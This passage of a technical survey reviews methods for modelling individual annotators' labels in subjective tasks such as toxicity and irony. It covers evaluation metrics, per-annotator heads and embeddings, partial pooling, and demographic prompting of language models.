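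The oracle's average also hides large differences between annotators. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) compared each annotator's labels with the majority labels using Cohen's kappa, a chance-corrected agreement score. For disgust labels, 27 of 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3.

He and colleagues add a control for models that receive examples of a person's earlier judgments. They replace the examples with another person's and keep everything else the same. If the score doesn't fall, the model was learning about the task from the examples, not about the person.

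The noise ceiling shows how much room there is to improve on the best baseline. If the baseline gets 70% and the ceiling is 80%, a model at 75% has made half of the possible improvement. The same score would be a poor result if the ceiling were 95%, because the model would have made only a fifth of the possible improvement.

### An example with three annotators

Suppose three annotators label four comments, with 1 for toxic and 0 for not toxic.

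| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Majority label | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two deviation items are A's label for item 2 and C's label for item 3. Predicting the majority label for everyone gets both wrong and the other ten labels right.

A model that has learned that A is lenient and C is strict predicts 0, 0, 0, 0 for A, 1, 1, 0, 0 for B and 1, 1, 1, 1 for C. It also gets ten labels right, including both deviation items, but it is wrong about A on item 1 and C on item 4.

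| Predictor | Labels right | Deviation items right | Macro-F1, averaged over annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item's true majority label | 10 of 12 | 0 of 2 | 0.82 |
| Strictness model | 10 of 12 | 2 of 2 | 0.62 |
| Own-majority | 8 of 12 | 2 of 2 | 0.40 |
| Overall most frequent label | 6 of 12 | 1 of 2 | 0.32 |

(B uses both labels equally often, and so do the three annotators together. Either way of breaking these ties gives the same scores.)

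The top two predictors tie on accuracy, and the other two scores rank them in opposite orders. The strictness model has a low macro-F1 because it mislabels the only comment that A calls toxic and the only one that C calls harmless. The own-majority baseline gets both deviation items right without using the text, so success on deviation items doesn't prove that a model understands why someone objects.

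The majority predictor would suit a builder who needs one label per comment, for example to train a general toxicity filter. It would be useless for finding contested comments or representing A and C, because it predicts that all annotators will give a comment the same label.

The strictness model would be better for a filter that adapts to each user, or for a panel in which minority views must appear. It is poor at identifying contested comments, because it predicts a two-to-one split on all four. A system that used it to send contested comments to a human moderator would send every one. Its predicted majorities are all correct here only because its two mistakes fall on different items. If it had been wrong about both A and B on item 1, its predicted majority for that item would have changed.

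### PersEval: separating annotators from users

The people who label a dataset are often not the people who later use a system trained on it. *PERSEVAL* (Lo, Casola and colleagues, 2025) introduces PersEval, a framework for testing models that is built around this difference. The framework separates the people who supply the training labels, called annotators, from the people in the test set, called users.

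A model may receive a user's traits, such as gender and generation, or only an ID. An ID gives no information about a new user, so the model must also receive a few of that user's labels, either during training or at prediction time. With traits, these labels are optional. PersEval normally removes every test text from the training data, but an "extended" version leaves these texts in, with the annotators' labels.

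Lo and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on five datasets. The table compares its F1 without information about people to its F1 with the most helpful form of that information. The scores are for the positive label, such as "ironic", except for DICES, which has three labels and uses macro-F1.

| Dataset | Task | People | Texts | F1 on new texts: text only / with information | F1 on texts seen in training: text only / with information |
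|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BREXIT | Hate speech | 6 | 1,120 | 0.567 / 0.558 | 0.592 / 0.587 |
| EPIC | Irony | 74 | 3,000 | 0.555 / 0.550 | 0.579 / 0.586 |
| MHS | Hate speech | 7,912 | 39,565 | 0.688 / 0.692 | 0.696 / 0.700 |
| MD-Agreement | Offensiveness | 819 | 10,753 | 0.665 / 0.665 | 0.667 / 0.681 |
| DICES | Chatbot safety | 123 | 350 | 0.340 / 0.434 | 0.440 / 0.457 |

Information about people made a substantial difference only on DICES, and mostly on new texts. When the training data included the test conversations, the text-only model improved by 0.10, and the benefit of knowing the user shrank from 0.094 to 0.017. Part of that improvement may come from the larger training set. Still, whether the training and test sets share texts can greatly change how useful information about people appears to be.

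The choice of average matters in PersEval too. On the extended version of BREXIT, adding users' traits lowered the pooled F1 from 0.592 to 0.587 but raised the average over users from 0.543 to 0.557. The whole dataset has only six users, so one of them could account for that difference.

Lo and colleagues also prompted Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral without fine-tuning them, and these models generally did worse than RoBERTa. Describing users' traits in the prompt had mixed effects, although they state that it consistently helps. On irony, for example, the description lowered Llama's F1 from 0.529 to 0.484 and raised Mixtral's from 0.487 to 0.507.

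Showing the models five texts with the user's own labels worked more often, improving F1 in seven of the ten combinations of model and dataset when no traits were given. The examples also made predictions vary more between users, but this did not always bring the spread of predicted labels closer to that of the real labels. Lo and colleagues don't report an own-majority baseline, so some of the improvement may come from the models learning how often each user says yes.

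### When the ranking depends on the score

Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2025), in *NLP-ResTeam at LeWiDi-2025*, tested how much the choice of score affects which model looks best. On each of four datasets, they trained five versions of one model that differed only in how they represented the annotator: by an ID, a "passport" of personal details, a "composite" summary of the texts the annotator assigned to each label, or the composite together with either the ID or the passport. No version came first on every dataset and every score.

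The problem is clearest in the results for MP, a dataset in which 506 people labelled short exchanges in nine languages for irony. The area under the ROC curve, the ranking score that Gordon and colleagues used, is multiplied by 100, so 50 is chance.

| Annotator information | Error rate, development set | Error rate, test set | F1 | Area under ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 32.3% | 32.2% | 32.5 | 52.7 |
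| Passport | 33.0% | 32.2% | 34.6 | 60.4 |
| Composite | 32.4% | 32.3% | 38.0 | 60.2 |
| Composite and ID | 32.4% | 33.6% | 36.8 | 60.6 |
| Composite and passport | 31.8% | 35.3% | 39.1 | 61.8 |

The composite and passport together give the best F1, the best ranking and the lowest error rate on the development set, which developers use while building a model. On the test set, this combination has the highest error rate of the five versions. A developer who looked only at test errors would choose the ID or the passport alone, although the ID version ranks ironic replies barely better than chance.

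Some changes of rank in the study are not meaningful. On the sarcasm dataset, the five versions' F1 scores range only from 23.1 to 23.8, and random variation could easily reorder them. On the VariErrNLI dataset, the composite has both the lowest error rate and the lowest F1. But the F1 figures there match the error rates digit for digit, so this apparent reversal may be a reporting mistake.

Leonardelli and colleagues report that a baseline of always predicting the most frequent label has an error rate of 31.6% on the MP test set, lower than that of any of the five versions.

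## Training a model with a separate component for each annotator

A model that receives only a text predicts the same label for every annotator. To make different predictions for different annotators, it needs a component that depends on the annotator. Supervised models of this kind differ mainly in how large that component is and how much of the rest of the model the annotators share. These models all learn from triples of a text, an annotator and that annotator's label, and ignore text-annotator pairs that have no label.

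Most of these designs date from 2021 to 2023 and use BERT or a closely related model, as some entries to LeWiDi-2025 still did. Their scores are useful for comparing designs within a study, but are a poor guide to how accurate current language models could be.

### One output head per annotator

Davani and colleagues give each annotator a separate output layer, or head, on top of a shared BERT encoder. Let h_i be the encoder's list of 768 numbers for text i. Annotator j's head multiplies this list by its own weights W_j, adds its own offsets c_j, and rescales the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one:

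p_ij = softmax(W_j h_i + c_j)

Write p_ij(y_ij) for the probability that the model gives to the label annotator j really chose. Training minimises the loss

L = −(the sum of log p_ij(y_ij) over all pairs in which annotator j labelled text i)

Every label in the dataset helps train the encoder, but only annotator j's own labels train head j. For a new text, the model runs the encoder once and then all the heads, which gives one prediction per annotator.

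Davani and colleagues compared this model with three others on the Gab Hate Corpus. The F1 scores are for the "hate" label.

| Model | F1, majority labels | F1, individual labels | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One BERT trained on majority labels | 57.3 | not reported | 20.5 minutes |
| A separate BERT for each annotator | 53.5 | 60.9 | 158.4 minutes |
| Shared BERT, one layer with 18 outputs | 56.9 | 60.7 | 22.8 minutes |
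| Shared BERT, 18 heads | 59.5 | 63.2 | 22.3 minutes |

The 18 heads add hardly any training time, and their combined vote predicts the majority label better than a model trained on majority labels. The separate BERT models are the worst at predicting the majority label, probably because each is trained only on the posts that one annotator labeled.

Details of training could explain the 18 heads' 2.2-point lead over majority-vote training. For yes-or-no labels, the last two models in the table can represent exactly the same predictions, because each computes one weighted sum of h_i per annotator. The 2.5-point difference between them must therefore come from such details. Davani and colleagues also don't report how well the majority-trained model predicts individual labels, so the comparison on those labels has no baseline.

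The heads also show where people are likely to disagree. If a share q of the heads predicts "hate", the variance of the predictions is q(1 − q), which is at most 0.25. The variance averaged 0.049 when the predicted majority was right and 0.170 when it was wrong. It also followed the annotators' real disagreement more closely than standard measures of a model's confidence did. However, Davani and colleagues trained another model to predict the amount of disagreement directly from the text, and it did about equally well. Someone who only wants to find contested posts therefore doesn't need a head for each annotator.

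Annotator-specific heads need many labels per person. In GoEmotions, which has 82 annotators, they beat majority-vote training on only two of six emotions. Twenty-nine annotators had fewer than 1,000 training labels, and six of them had fewer than 100. The emotions are also rare. On average, annotators marked fear in only 1.6% of posts, so a person with 100 labels would have one or two examples of it, and some people had none. When Davani and colleagues kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels, the heads did better than majority-vote training on four of the six emotions, although the ranges of scores still overlapped.

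### How much to borrow from other annotators

A head for a yes-or-no task contains 1,538 numbers (two sets of 768 weights, plus two offsets). Ten labels can't determine that many numbers, so a model of someone who gave only ten labels must rely mostly on what it learned from other annotators. Statisticians call this pooling. A text-only model pools completely because it treats all annotators as one person, while a separate BERT for each annotator doesn't pool at all. Partial pooling lies in between, and the right amount depends on how many labels the person has given and how much people really differ.

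Strictness is the easiest part to work out. Suppose annotators on average call half of all comments toxic, and one of them has called eight out of ten toxic. Without pooling, her estimated rate is 80%. With complete pooling it is 50%. A partially pooled estimate is

estimate = (n × own rate + k × average rate) / (n + k)

where n is the number of labels she has given and k is the weight of the average, counted in labels. If m is the average rate and v is the variance of people's true rates, a standard choice for yes-or-no labels is k = m(1 − m)/v − 1. When true rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, k is about 10, so ten labels from the annotator count as much as the average does. When the standard deviation is only 5 points, k is 99.

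| Labels from an annotator who calls 80% toxic | Estimate if people differ by 15 points | Estimate if people differ by 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 53% |
| 100 | 77% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 77% |

The same reasoning applies to an annotator's reactions to particular topics, but there the model must rely more on other annotators' labels, because few of any one annotator's labels concern a given topic.

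Relying too much on other annotators' data also has a drawback. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Jury Learning* that a model may group people who look similar and so erase the views of unusual individuals, particularly when it has little data on them.

One way to pool labels across annotators is to cluster annotators by how often they agree and train one component per cluster, as *Beyond Majority Voting* does. In its experiments, this did better than both training on majority votes and training a separate component for each annotator. An annotator who has given only ten labels benefits from the labels of everyone in the cluster, although ten may be too few to choose the right cluster.

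### Annotator embeddings

An annotator embedding is a list of numbers that represents how one person labels. The model learns it during training, together with a single head that all annotators share. Xu and Jurgens consider this approach more suitable than separate heads for datasets with thousands of annotators and few labels from each.

*Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* introduces a simple version, AART. It adds the annotator's embedding f_j to the text's embedding e_i and passes the sum to the shared head. Its loss has three parts:

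L = prediction loss + λ × (total size of the annotator embeddings) + α × (contrastive loss)

The prediction loss is the same as for separate heads. The second part of the loss keeps each annotator's embedding close to zero unless their labels provide evidence for moving it, which is a form of partial pooling. The contrastive loss moves two annotators' embeddings closer together when the annotators gave a text the same label, and further apart when they gave it different labels. The constants λ and α weight the last two parts.

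The paper compares AART with Davani and colleagues' design on three datasets. Each cell below gives the macro-F1 averaged over annotators, followed by the macro-F1 over all labels at once.

| Dataset | Annotators | Average labels each | Majority-trained | Separate heads | AART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 819 | 60 | 66.8 / 72.0 | 61.9 / 74.2 | 69.7 / 77.4 |
| Irony | 74 | 192 | 58.6 / 60.2 | 57.3 / 66.8 | 59.7 / 66.2 |
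| Toxic tweets | 334 | 35 | 68.6 / 72.0 | 66.6 / 77.7 | 71.1 / 80.0 |

Separate heads score higher than majority-vote training when results are averaged over all labels, but lower when each annotator is weighted equally, evidently because they predict prolific annotators' labels well and other annotators' labels badly. For offensive tweets, the gap in accuracy between the quarter of annotators with the fewest labels and everyone else was 0.14 with separate heads and 0.06 with AART. In the irony data, where nearly everyone labelled about 200 texts, separate heads did about as well as AART when results were averaged over all labels.

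AART may be learning little more than strictness. The paper describes the shared head only as a fully connected layer. If it is a single linear layer with weights W and offsets c, then

W(e_i + f_j) + c = W e_i + W f_j + c

The annotator contributes only W f_j, which is the same for every text. The embedding can therefore represent a person as stricter about everything, but not as someone who objects to insults about nationality and tolerates swearing. A separate head could learn that pattern, given enough labels. AART's better scores would then mean that most people in these datasets have given enough labels to show how strict they are, but little else.

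Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, add the annotator's embedding at the input of BERT, so all its later layers can combine it with the words. They also multiply the embedding by a weight that depends on both the text and the person:

weight_ij = (W_s s_i) · (W_a a_j)

Here s_i is the average of the text's word embeddings, a_j is the annotator's embedding, and W_s and W_a are learned matrices. An annotator's influence on the prediction can therefore vary from text to text.

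They also test a second representation, the "annotation embedding". The model learns one vector for each possible label, and a person's annotation embedding is the average of the vectors for the labels they gave to other texts. The average depends only on how often the person used each label, so it reflects how strict they are but contains no information about the content of the texts.

The table shows accuracy with the basic version of BERT on the five datasets with more than 50 annotators. All the annotators in the test sets also appear in training.

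| Dataset | Annotators | Own-majority | Text only | With annotation embedding | With annotator embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 1,481 | 49.5% | 47.1% | 62.9% | 60.2% |
| Humour | 1,059 | 45.7% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 58.2% |
| Offensive tweets | 819 | 61.7% | 75.1% | 76.7% | 75.7% |
| Entailment | 496 | 25.6% | 40.8% | 44.0% | 44.2% |
| GoEmotions | 82 | 41.3% | 63.0% | 68.5% | 70.0% |

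The improvement is by far the largest on sentiment, the only dataset where the text-only model does worse than the own-majority baseline. Knowing how often each person uses each label is enough to produce that improvement and most of the improvement on the other datasets. The annotator embedding does clearly better than these label frequencies alone only on humour and GoEmotions, by about 1.5 points. GoEmotions has about 2,400 labels per person, so it gives the model the best chance to learn more about each person than their strictness.

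For annotators not seen in training, neither embedding improved on the text-only model. On sentiment, accuracy fell from 43.9% to 40.8% with the annotator embedding and to 37.0% with the annotation embedding. Writing the annotator's ID into the text didn't help either, even for annotators seen in training. On offensive tweets, it reduced accuracy from 75.1% to 64.8%. Larger models such as Llama 3 do benefit from IDs after fine-tuning. Using a larger version of BERT made little difference on these five datasets.

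### Adding information about groups

If a person has given few labels, a model can also use labels from people who share their age, race or politics. Gordon and colleagues' jury learning system lets a user choose a panel of annotators by such characteristics. It predicts each annotator's rating from embeddings of the text, the annotator and each group the annotator belongs to. A network designed for recommender systems multiplies parts of these embeddings together, so the effect of a word can depend on who reads it. Training minimises the squared difference between predicted and real ratings.

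The training data come from a set of 107,620 social media comments with five toxicity ratings each, on a scale from 0 to 4. The 17,280 annotators gave an average of about 31 ratings each. On new comments, the mean absolute error (the average distance between the predicted and the actual rating) was 0.90 for a text-only model, 0.81 with group information and 0.61 with both group information and annotator embeddings. Adding annotator embeddings reduced the error by about twice as much as adding group information did. Gordon and colleagues didn't test annotator embeddings without group information, so it isn't clear whether group information still helps when the model has an embedding for each annotator.

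The improvement was largest for people whose ratings the text-only model predicted poorly. That model's error was 1.12 for Black annotators and 0.83 for Asian annotators, compared with 0.65 and 0.62 for the full model. The full model's average predicted rating for a panel was more accurate still, with an error of 0.27 on 550 comments that had ten raters each. Gordon and colleagues report 0.41 for the text-only model, but they appear to have measured it on the whole test set, where a typical average covers only five ratings and is therefore noisier.

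*When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) uses the same dataset to predict how the people a comment targets would rate it. The first model, based on RoBERTa, predicts an annotator's rating from a description of the annotator followed by the comment. The description gives demographic details and answers to a short survey, such as which social media the person uses and whether they think toxic comments are a problem. A second model, based on GPT-2, identifies the groups the comment might harm, and the first model then predicts ratings for annotators in those groups.

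| Information about the annotator | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.88 |
| ID | 0.92 |
| Demographics | 0.79 |
| Survey answers | 0.79 |
| Demographics and survey answers | 0.69 |
| Demographics, survey answers and ID | 0.74 |

For members of the targeted group, the error on individual ratings fell from 0.89 to 0.73, and the error on their average rating fell from 0.76 to 0.59. Identifying the targeted group is the weaker step. On 100 comments the researchers labelled by hand, the second model identified exactly the right groups for 58% and was at least partly right for 81%.

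The model may partly be using the descriptions to identify individual annotators and apply what it learned about their habits. More than 91% of the distinct combinations of answers belonged to only one annotator, and the researchers split the data by comment, so the model had probably seen most test annotators in training. This can't explain the whole improvement, because a description with only race, social media use and the opinion on toxic comments fits about 31 annotators on average and still reduced the error to 0.79. The further fall to 0.69 is harder to interpret without a test on new annotators.

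DEM-MoE, which Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, introduced, uses groups to decide which part of the model makes the prediction. It contains several small networks called experts. For each prediction it works as follows:

1. It joins the embeddings of the text, the annotator and the annotator's demographics into one list of numbers, x.
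2. A small network called a gate gives every expert a probability, p = softmax(W x + b).
3. The two or three experts with the highest probabilities each process x.
4. The model adds up their outputs, weighted by those probabilities, and converts the result into a rating.

The model learns which experts to use for each group during training, rather than having them assigned in advance. Besides the squared prediction error, the loss includes terms that encourage the model to use all the experts, make their outputs different and send different groups to different experts. Another term keeps the annotator and demographic embeddings close to a common starting distribution, as AART's size penalty does.

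Xu and colleagues tested DEM-MoE on five datasets. On the toxicity data that Gordon and colleagues used, it had the lowest error for every type of demographic group. It also did well on two other datasets with low agreement, one on offensiveness and one with ratings of how doctors talk to patients. On the chatbot conversations in DICES, where demographics predicted ratings only weakly, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B did better. Two of DEM-MoE's experts handled nearly all the DICES predictions.

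In these experiments, the jury learning model did much worse than the competing models on the toxicity data, although Gordon and colleagues report strong results there. This is possibly because only about 40% of annotators appeared in both the training and test data. Xu and colleagues use one default embedding for unfamiliar annotators, which removes most of the advantage of modelling individuals. DEM-MoE is also hard to tune because three of its loss terms change weight over three phases of training, which alone gives a developer nine values to set for each dataset.

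### Small adapters generated by a second network

Adapters let the annotator change how the model processes the text, not just the final step. A common type, LoRA, leaves a large weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two narrow matrices:

W_j = W + B_j A_j

A full matrix in BERT's basic version might have 768 rows and 768 columns, or 589,824 weights. If B_j has eight columns and A_j has eight rows, the adapter adds only 12,288 weights, which is still far too many to learn from ten labels.

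*Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation* therefore trains a second network, a hypernetwork, to generate each annotator's adapter. The hypernetwork is trained on all annotators' labels, so one person's labels can improve the adapters of others. This is another form of partial pooling. Unlike AART's sum, it can represent different reactions to different topics.

On the Brexit hate speech dataset, adapters trained separately for each person did no better than generated ones, even though the same six people had labelled every tweet, which favoured separate training. Sharing across annotators therefore did no harm when labels were plentiful, but this result doesn't show how well a generated adapter works for someone with ten labels, where sharing should matter most.

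### When training is preferable to prompting

Training makes most sense when a fixed group of annotators has already labelled many texts and the goal is to predict their labels for many more. Separate heads suit a small panel of annotators with at least 1,000 labels each. Embeddings are safer for hundreds of annotators with 20 to 200 labels each. Group information is worth adding if it clearly predicts the labels and there is enough data for each combination of characteristics. DEM-MoE did better on the toxicity data, which had 213 ratings per combination, than on the politeness data, which had 44. Generated adapters are worth trying when annotators react differently to different topics, but less evidence supports them.

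These models also take little compute to train. Xu and colleagues needed 20 to 30 minutes on one GPU to train DEM-MoE on each of their smaller datasets. A developer can run such a model on private texts without sending them to an outside company.

Xu and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison with prompting. They gave Llama 3.3 70B each annotator's demographics and asked it for a rating without training it on the task. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on real ratings, again with demographics. The ranges in the last column span the averages for different types of group, such as gender and age. All figures are mean absolute errors, on a three-point scale for DICES and a five-point scale for the others.

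| Dataset | Always predicting the average | Prompted Llama 70B | Fine-tuned Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.57–0.76 |
| Politeness | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.59–0.63 |
| Toxicity | 1.05 | 0.93 | 0.69–0.86 |
| Doctors' communication | 0.87 | 1.02 | 0.84–0.92 |
| DICES | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.63–0.64 |

Fine-tuning did better than prompting on every dataset except DICES. On politeness and doctors' communication, the prompted model did worse than always predicting the average rating, perhaps because it had no information about how people in these datasets use the scale. Newer models, or prompts that include some of the person's earlier labels, may do better. For doctors' communication, even the fine-tuned Llama did worse than a simple model trained only on annotators' past ratings, without the text or demographics. When individual habits matter this much, a trained annotator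 embedding is a good starting point.

Prompting is more practical when the labelling question changes often, because a trained model needs new labels for each new question. Prompting also has an advantage for annotators who haven't labelled anything, because they have no trained head or embedding.

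## Describing annotators by their demographics

Trained heads and embeddings need labels from the person they represent. For someone who has labelled nothing, a dataset builder may know only a few facts, such as their age, gender, race and education. In sociodemographic prompting, the builder puts these facts into the prompt and asks a language model to answer as that person would. Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, use a prompt much like this one:

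> How toxic would a white woman aged 25 to 34, with a master's degree and liberal political views, find the comment below? Choose one of five answers, from "not toxic" to "extremely toxic".

Describing an annotator by her demographics can work only if people with her profile label the comment differently from other people, and if the model has learned how they differ. She must also be fairly typical of those who share her profile, because the prompt contains nothing else about her. Two people with the same profile get the same prompt, so any difference between their predicted labels is random. In one sentiment dataset, 86 annotators are white women in their fifties with some college education or an associate's degree, and a prompt with only these details would be the same for all of them.

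### How much a profile can explain

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, estimated how much of the variation in labels such profiles could explain. They fitted the following model to ten datasets:

y_ij = μ + β·x_j + a_i + e_ij

Here x_j lists annotator j's characteristics in numerical form, β holds the weight of each characteristic, a_i is the effect of the text, and e_ij is everything else. The term β·x_j is the part of an annotator's strictness that their profile predicts. The share of the variance that profiles explain is then

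share = (variance of β·x_j) / (total variance of y_ij)

It ranged from 0.5% to 10.6%. The table shows six of the datasets, with a survey question about voting for comparison.

| Task | Profile | Text | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness of emails | 1.4% | 44.0% | 54.6% |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 2.9% | 29.0% | 68.1% |
| Social bias in online posts | 3.1% | 72.7% | 24.2% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 3.6% | 29.3% | 67.1% |
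| Irony in online posts | 9.1% | 19.8% | 71.1% |
| Toxicity of online comments | 10.6% | 24.3% | 65.1% |
| Vote in the 2012 US presidential election | 71.9% | – | 28.1% |

The last column contains both noise and stable personal reactions that the profile doesn't predict. The toxicity profiles explain the most, perhaps partly because they include attitudes and habits as well as demographics.

A language model could in principle exceed these percentages, because the regression gives each characteristic the same effect on every text. In Sap and colleagues' study, for example, conservative annotators were more lenient than liberals about anti-Black posts but tended to be stricter about African American English. In a dataset with both kinds of text, the two effects would partly cancel out in the regression, but a language model could use both.

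### The ecological fallacy

Demographic profiles can explain very little about individual labels even when groups clearly differ. Suppose ten older and ten younger annotators judge a joke, and six of the older annotators and four of the younger ones call it offensive. A model that predicts "offensive" for every older person and "not offensive" for every younger person gets 12 of the 20 labels right, compared with 10 if it predicts the same label for everyone.

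Suppose two demographic groups contribute equal numbers of labels, and 60% of one group's labels are "offensive", compared with 40% of the other's. If "offensive" is coded as 1 and "not offensive" as 0, the labels have an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each group's average is 0.1 from the overall average, so the variance between groups is 0.1² = 0.01. The gap of 20 percentage points between the groups therefore accounts for only 4% of the variance in the labels.

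The ecological fallacy is the assumption that each person behaves like the average of their group. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) points out that white annotators may on average be more likely to label African American English as toxic, but that this doesn't mean every white annotator is.

A model can avoid the fallacy by giving each older person a 60% chance of finding the joke offensive. That would describe the group correctly but wouldn't identify the four who don't mind it. If those four react the same way to similar jokes, one earlier label from each of them would be more useful than any fact all ten older people share.

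### Early tests of prompting

Beck and colleagues tested 17 language models on seven datasets. For two of these, they knew the annotators' real profiles, so they could check predictions for individual people. The table shows accuracy for the two best models.

| Model | Toxicity: without / with profile | Sentiment: without / with profile |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (175 billion parameters) | 43% / 44% | 34% / 37% |
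| OPT-IML (30 billion parameters) | 42% / 45% | 28% / 32% |

The profiles often changed the models' answers without making them more accurate. In the most extreme case, they changed more than 80% of a model's predictions, but larger changes were not associated with larger improvements. Paraphrasing the instruction while keeping the same profile also changed up to 35% of predictions.

The other five datasets had no annotator profiles, so Beck and colleagues borrowed profiles from the toxicity dataset. They paired each text with five of these profiles, one per prompt, and took a majority vote over the predictions. On the Jigsaw comments, this raised OPT-IML's accuracy at predicting the majority label from 58% to 64%. The profiles belonged to other people, so the model can't have gained from knowing who labelled the comments. Voting over five slightly different prompts may have helped by reducing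 the effect of erratic answers.

Hu and Collier found similarly modest gains when they prompted six models on four datasets. On the three datasets with ratings, profiles reduced the average distance between predicted and real ratings by 0.05 to 0.22 points. GPT-4, the most accurate model overall, did slightly worse with profiles on all three. Llama 2 70B improved most, and its error on one toxicity dataset fell from 1.70 to 0.91. Profiles explained only about 3% of the variance in that sample, so most of this improvement must have another cause. The longer prompt may have helped the model use the rating scale sensibly.

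Profiles helped most on texts where annotators disagreed by a small margin, such as ratings of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. The models could move a prediction from 3 to 4 to suit a persona, but they rarely made the larger changes needed for texts with widely scattered ratings.

Hu and Collier then tested whether the models lacked knowledge about groups or the profiles lacked information about people. They asked the models to predict 600 Americans' answers to 21 survey questions, some of which were much easier than others to predict from a profile. One of the best models, a version of Llama 2 called Tulu 2, captured about 81% of the variance that a regression trained on the real answers explained. But when the regression explained less than 10% of the variance, the models' predictions often explained almost nothing. Most of the text datasets fall below that 10% level. Current models are far more capable,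 but they can't get information about a person that isn't in the profile.

### Newer tests

Atil, Passonneau and Mehrabi (2026), in *Robust Persona-Aware Toxicity Detection with Prompt Optimization and Learned Ensembling*, tried to improve demographic prompts. They used social media posts with offensiveness labels from eight groups, such as Black women and Asian men, and compared four prompts on eight models:

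- The default prompt had no persona.
- The persona prompt named the group.
- The optimised prompt was a persona prompt that GPT-4o revised repeatedly, using 100 labelled examples for training.
- The value-profile prompt described the group's apparent values. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote this description from 14 labelled examples.

The last three prompts usually did better than the default, but no prompt was best for every group and model. None of the prompts worked well for Hispanic women, who labelled 65% of the posts they were given as offensive, more than any other group. The persona prompts instead made models answer "not offensive" more often.

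The only method that consistently did better than every individual prompt used a small classifier, a support vector machine, to combine the four prompts' yes-or-no answers into one prediction. Four such answers have only 16 possible combinations, so the classifier in effect learns which label to predict for each. It can correct prompts that are too lenient for a group, but it needs real labels from that group, and Atil and colleagues trained it on 20% of each group's data. They also treated each group as a single persona, so their results don't show whether a model can predict how two Asian women's labels will differ.

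*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) tested demographic prompts on images. Its dataset, DIVE, contains harm ratings from 637 people for 1,000 AI-generated images, each shown with the request that produced it. The raters came in similar numbers from 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. Differences between groups were real but modest. For example, a Black rater gave a higher harm rating than a White rater 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Young Black raters were the most cohesive combination of age and ethnicity, but agreement among them was only 0.33, compared with 0.24 between them and everyone else.

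Rastogi and colleagues then asked a small Gemma model to rate the images from 0 to 4. They measured the rank correlation between its ratings and each group's, which is 1 when both put the images in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.024 without demographics and 0.23 with them. Adding five example ratings made almost no difference. They call the improvement small and inconsistent.

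Even that improvement may have little to do with demographics. Only the demographic prompts explained that 0 meant safe and 4 meant very unsafe. Without this explanation, the model may have used the scale inconsistently, which would also produce a correlation close to zero. A fair comparison would explain the scale in both prompts.

Developers might still want to add demographics because a model without them may reflect one group's views more than another's. Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs*, compared GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash with 219,359 human labels from five datasets on offensive language and hate speech. Both models matched White annotators' labels better than Black annotators' labels in every dataset that allowed the comparison. Other gaps varied between datasets. For example, the models matched women's labels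 better in four datasets and men's labels better in the fifth.

Alipour and colleagues found that gender and ethnicity explained little about whether a model agreed with a particular annotator. A regression with only these characteristics had a pseudo-R² (a measure of fit) of 0.015. Adding the text's difficulty, the annotator's sensitivity and their agreement with their own group raised it to 0.213. But these additions can't help a builder predict missing labels, because they are calculated from the labels themselves.

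### Training a model on demographics

Prompting might fail because models have never learned how groups differ on these tasks. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski and colleagues tested this by training a model on real labels together with the annotators' age, gender, race and education. They combined five datasets, for a total of 147,297 labels from 2,614 annotators.

| Task | Texts | Annotators | Labels | Labels per annotator |
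|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimacy of tweets | 1,993 | 261 | 12,516 | 48 |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 1,500 | 262 | 13,036 | 50 |
| Politeness of emails | 3,718 | 506 | 25,042 | 49 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 350 | 104 | 36,050 | 347 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 14,071 | 1,481 | 60,654 | 41 |

(The paper's lists of training and test data include 123 safety raters, not 104, so the experiments may have used about 7,000 more labels than this.)

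The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with four kinds of input: the text alone, or the text with the annotator's attributes, an ID, or both. An annotator might appear as "unique identifier 72" or as a Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree. They trained each version 30 times with different random seeds so that they could reliably detect small differences. They scored the predictions by macro-F1, treating each rating as a separate category.

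| Information added to the text | Known annotators, new texts | New annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | Small improvement on all five tasks | Almost no improvement |
| ID | Much larger improvement | Almost no improvement |
| Both | About the same as the ID alone | Almost no improvement |

The model can't use an annotator ID it didn't see in training. Demographic attributes, however, should help it predict new annotators' labels if it has learned how groups differ, because those annotators' ages, races and levels of education also appear in the training data. The attributes don't help with new annotators, which is strong evidence that the model learned little about groups that it could apply to other people.

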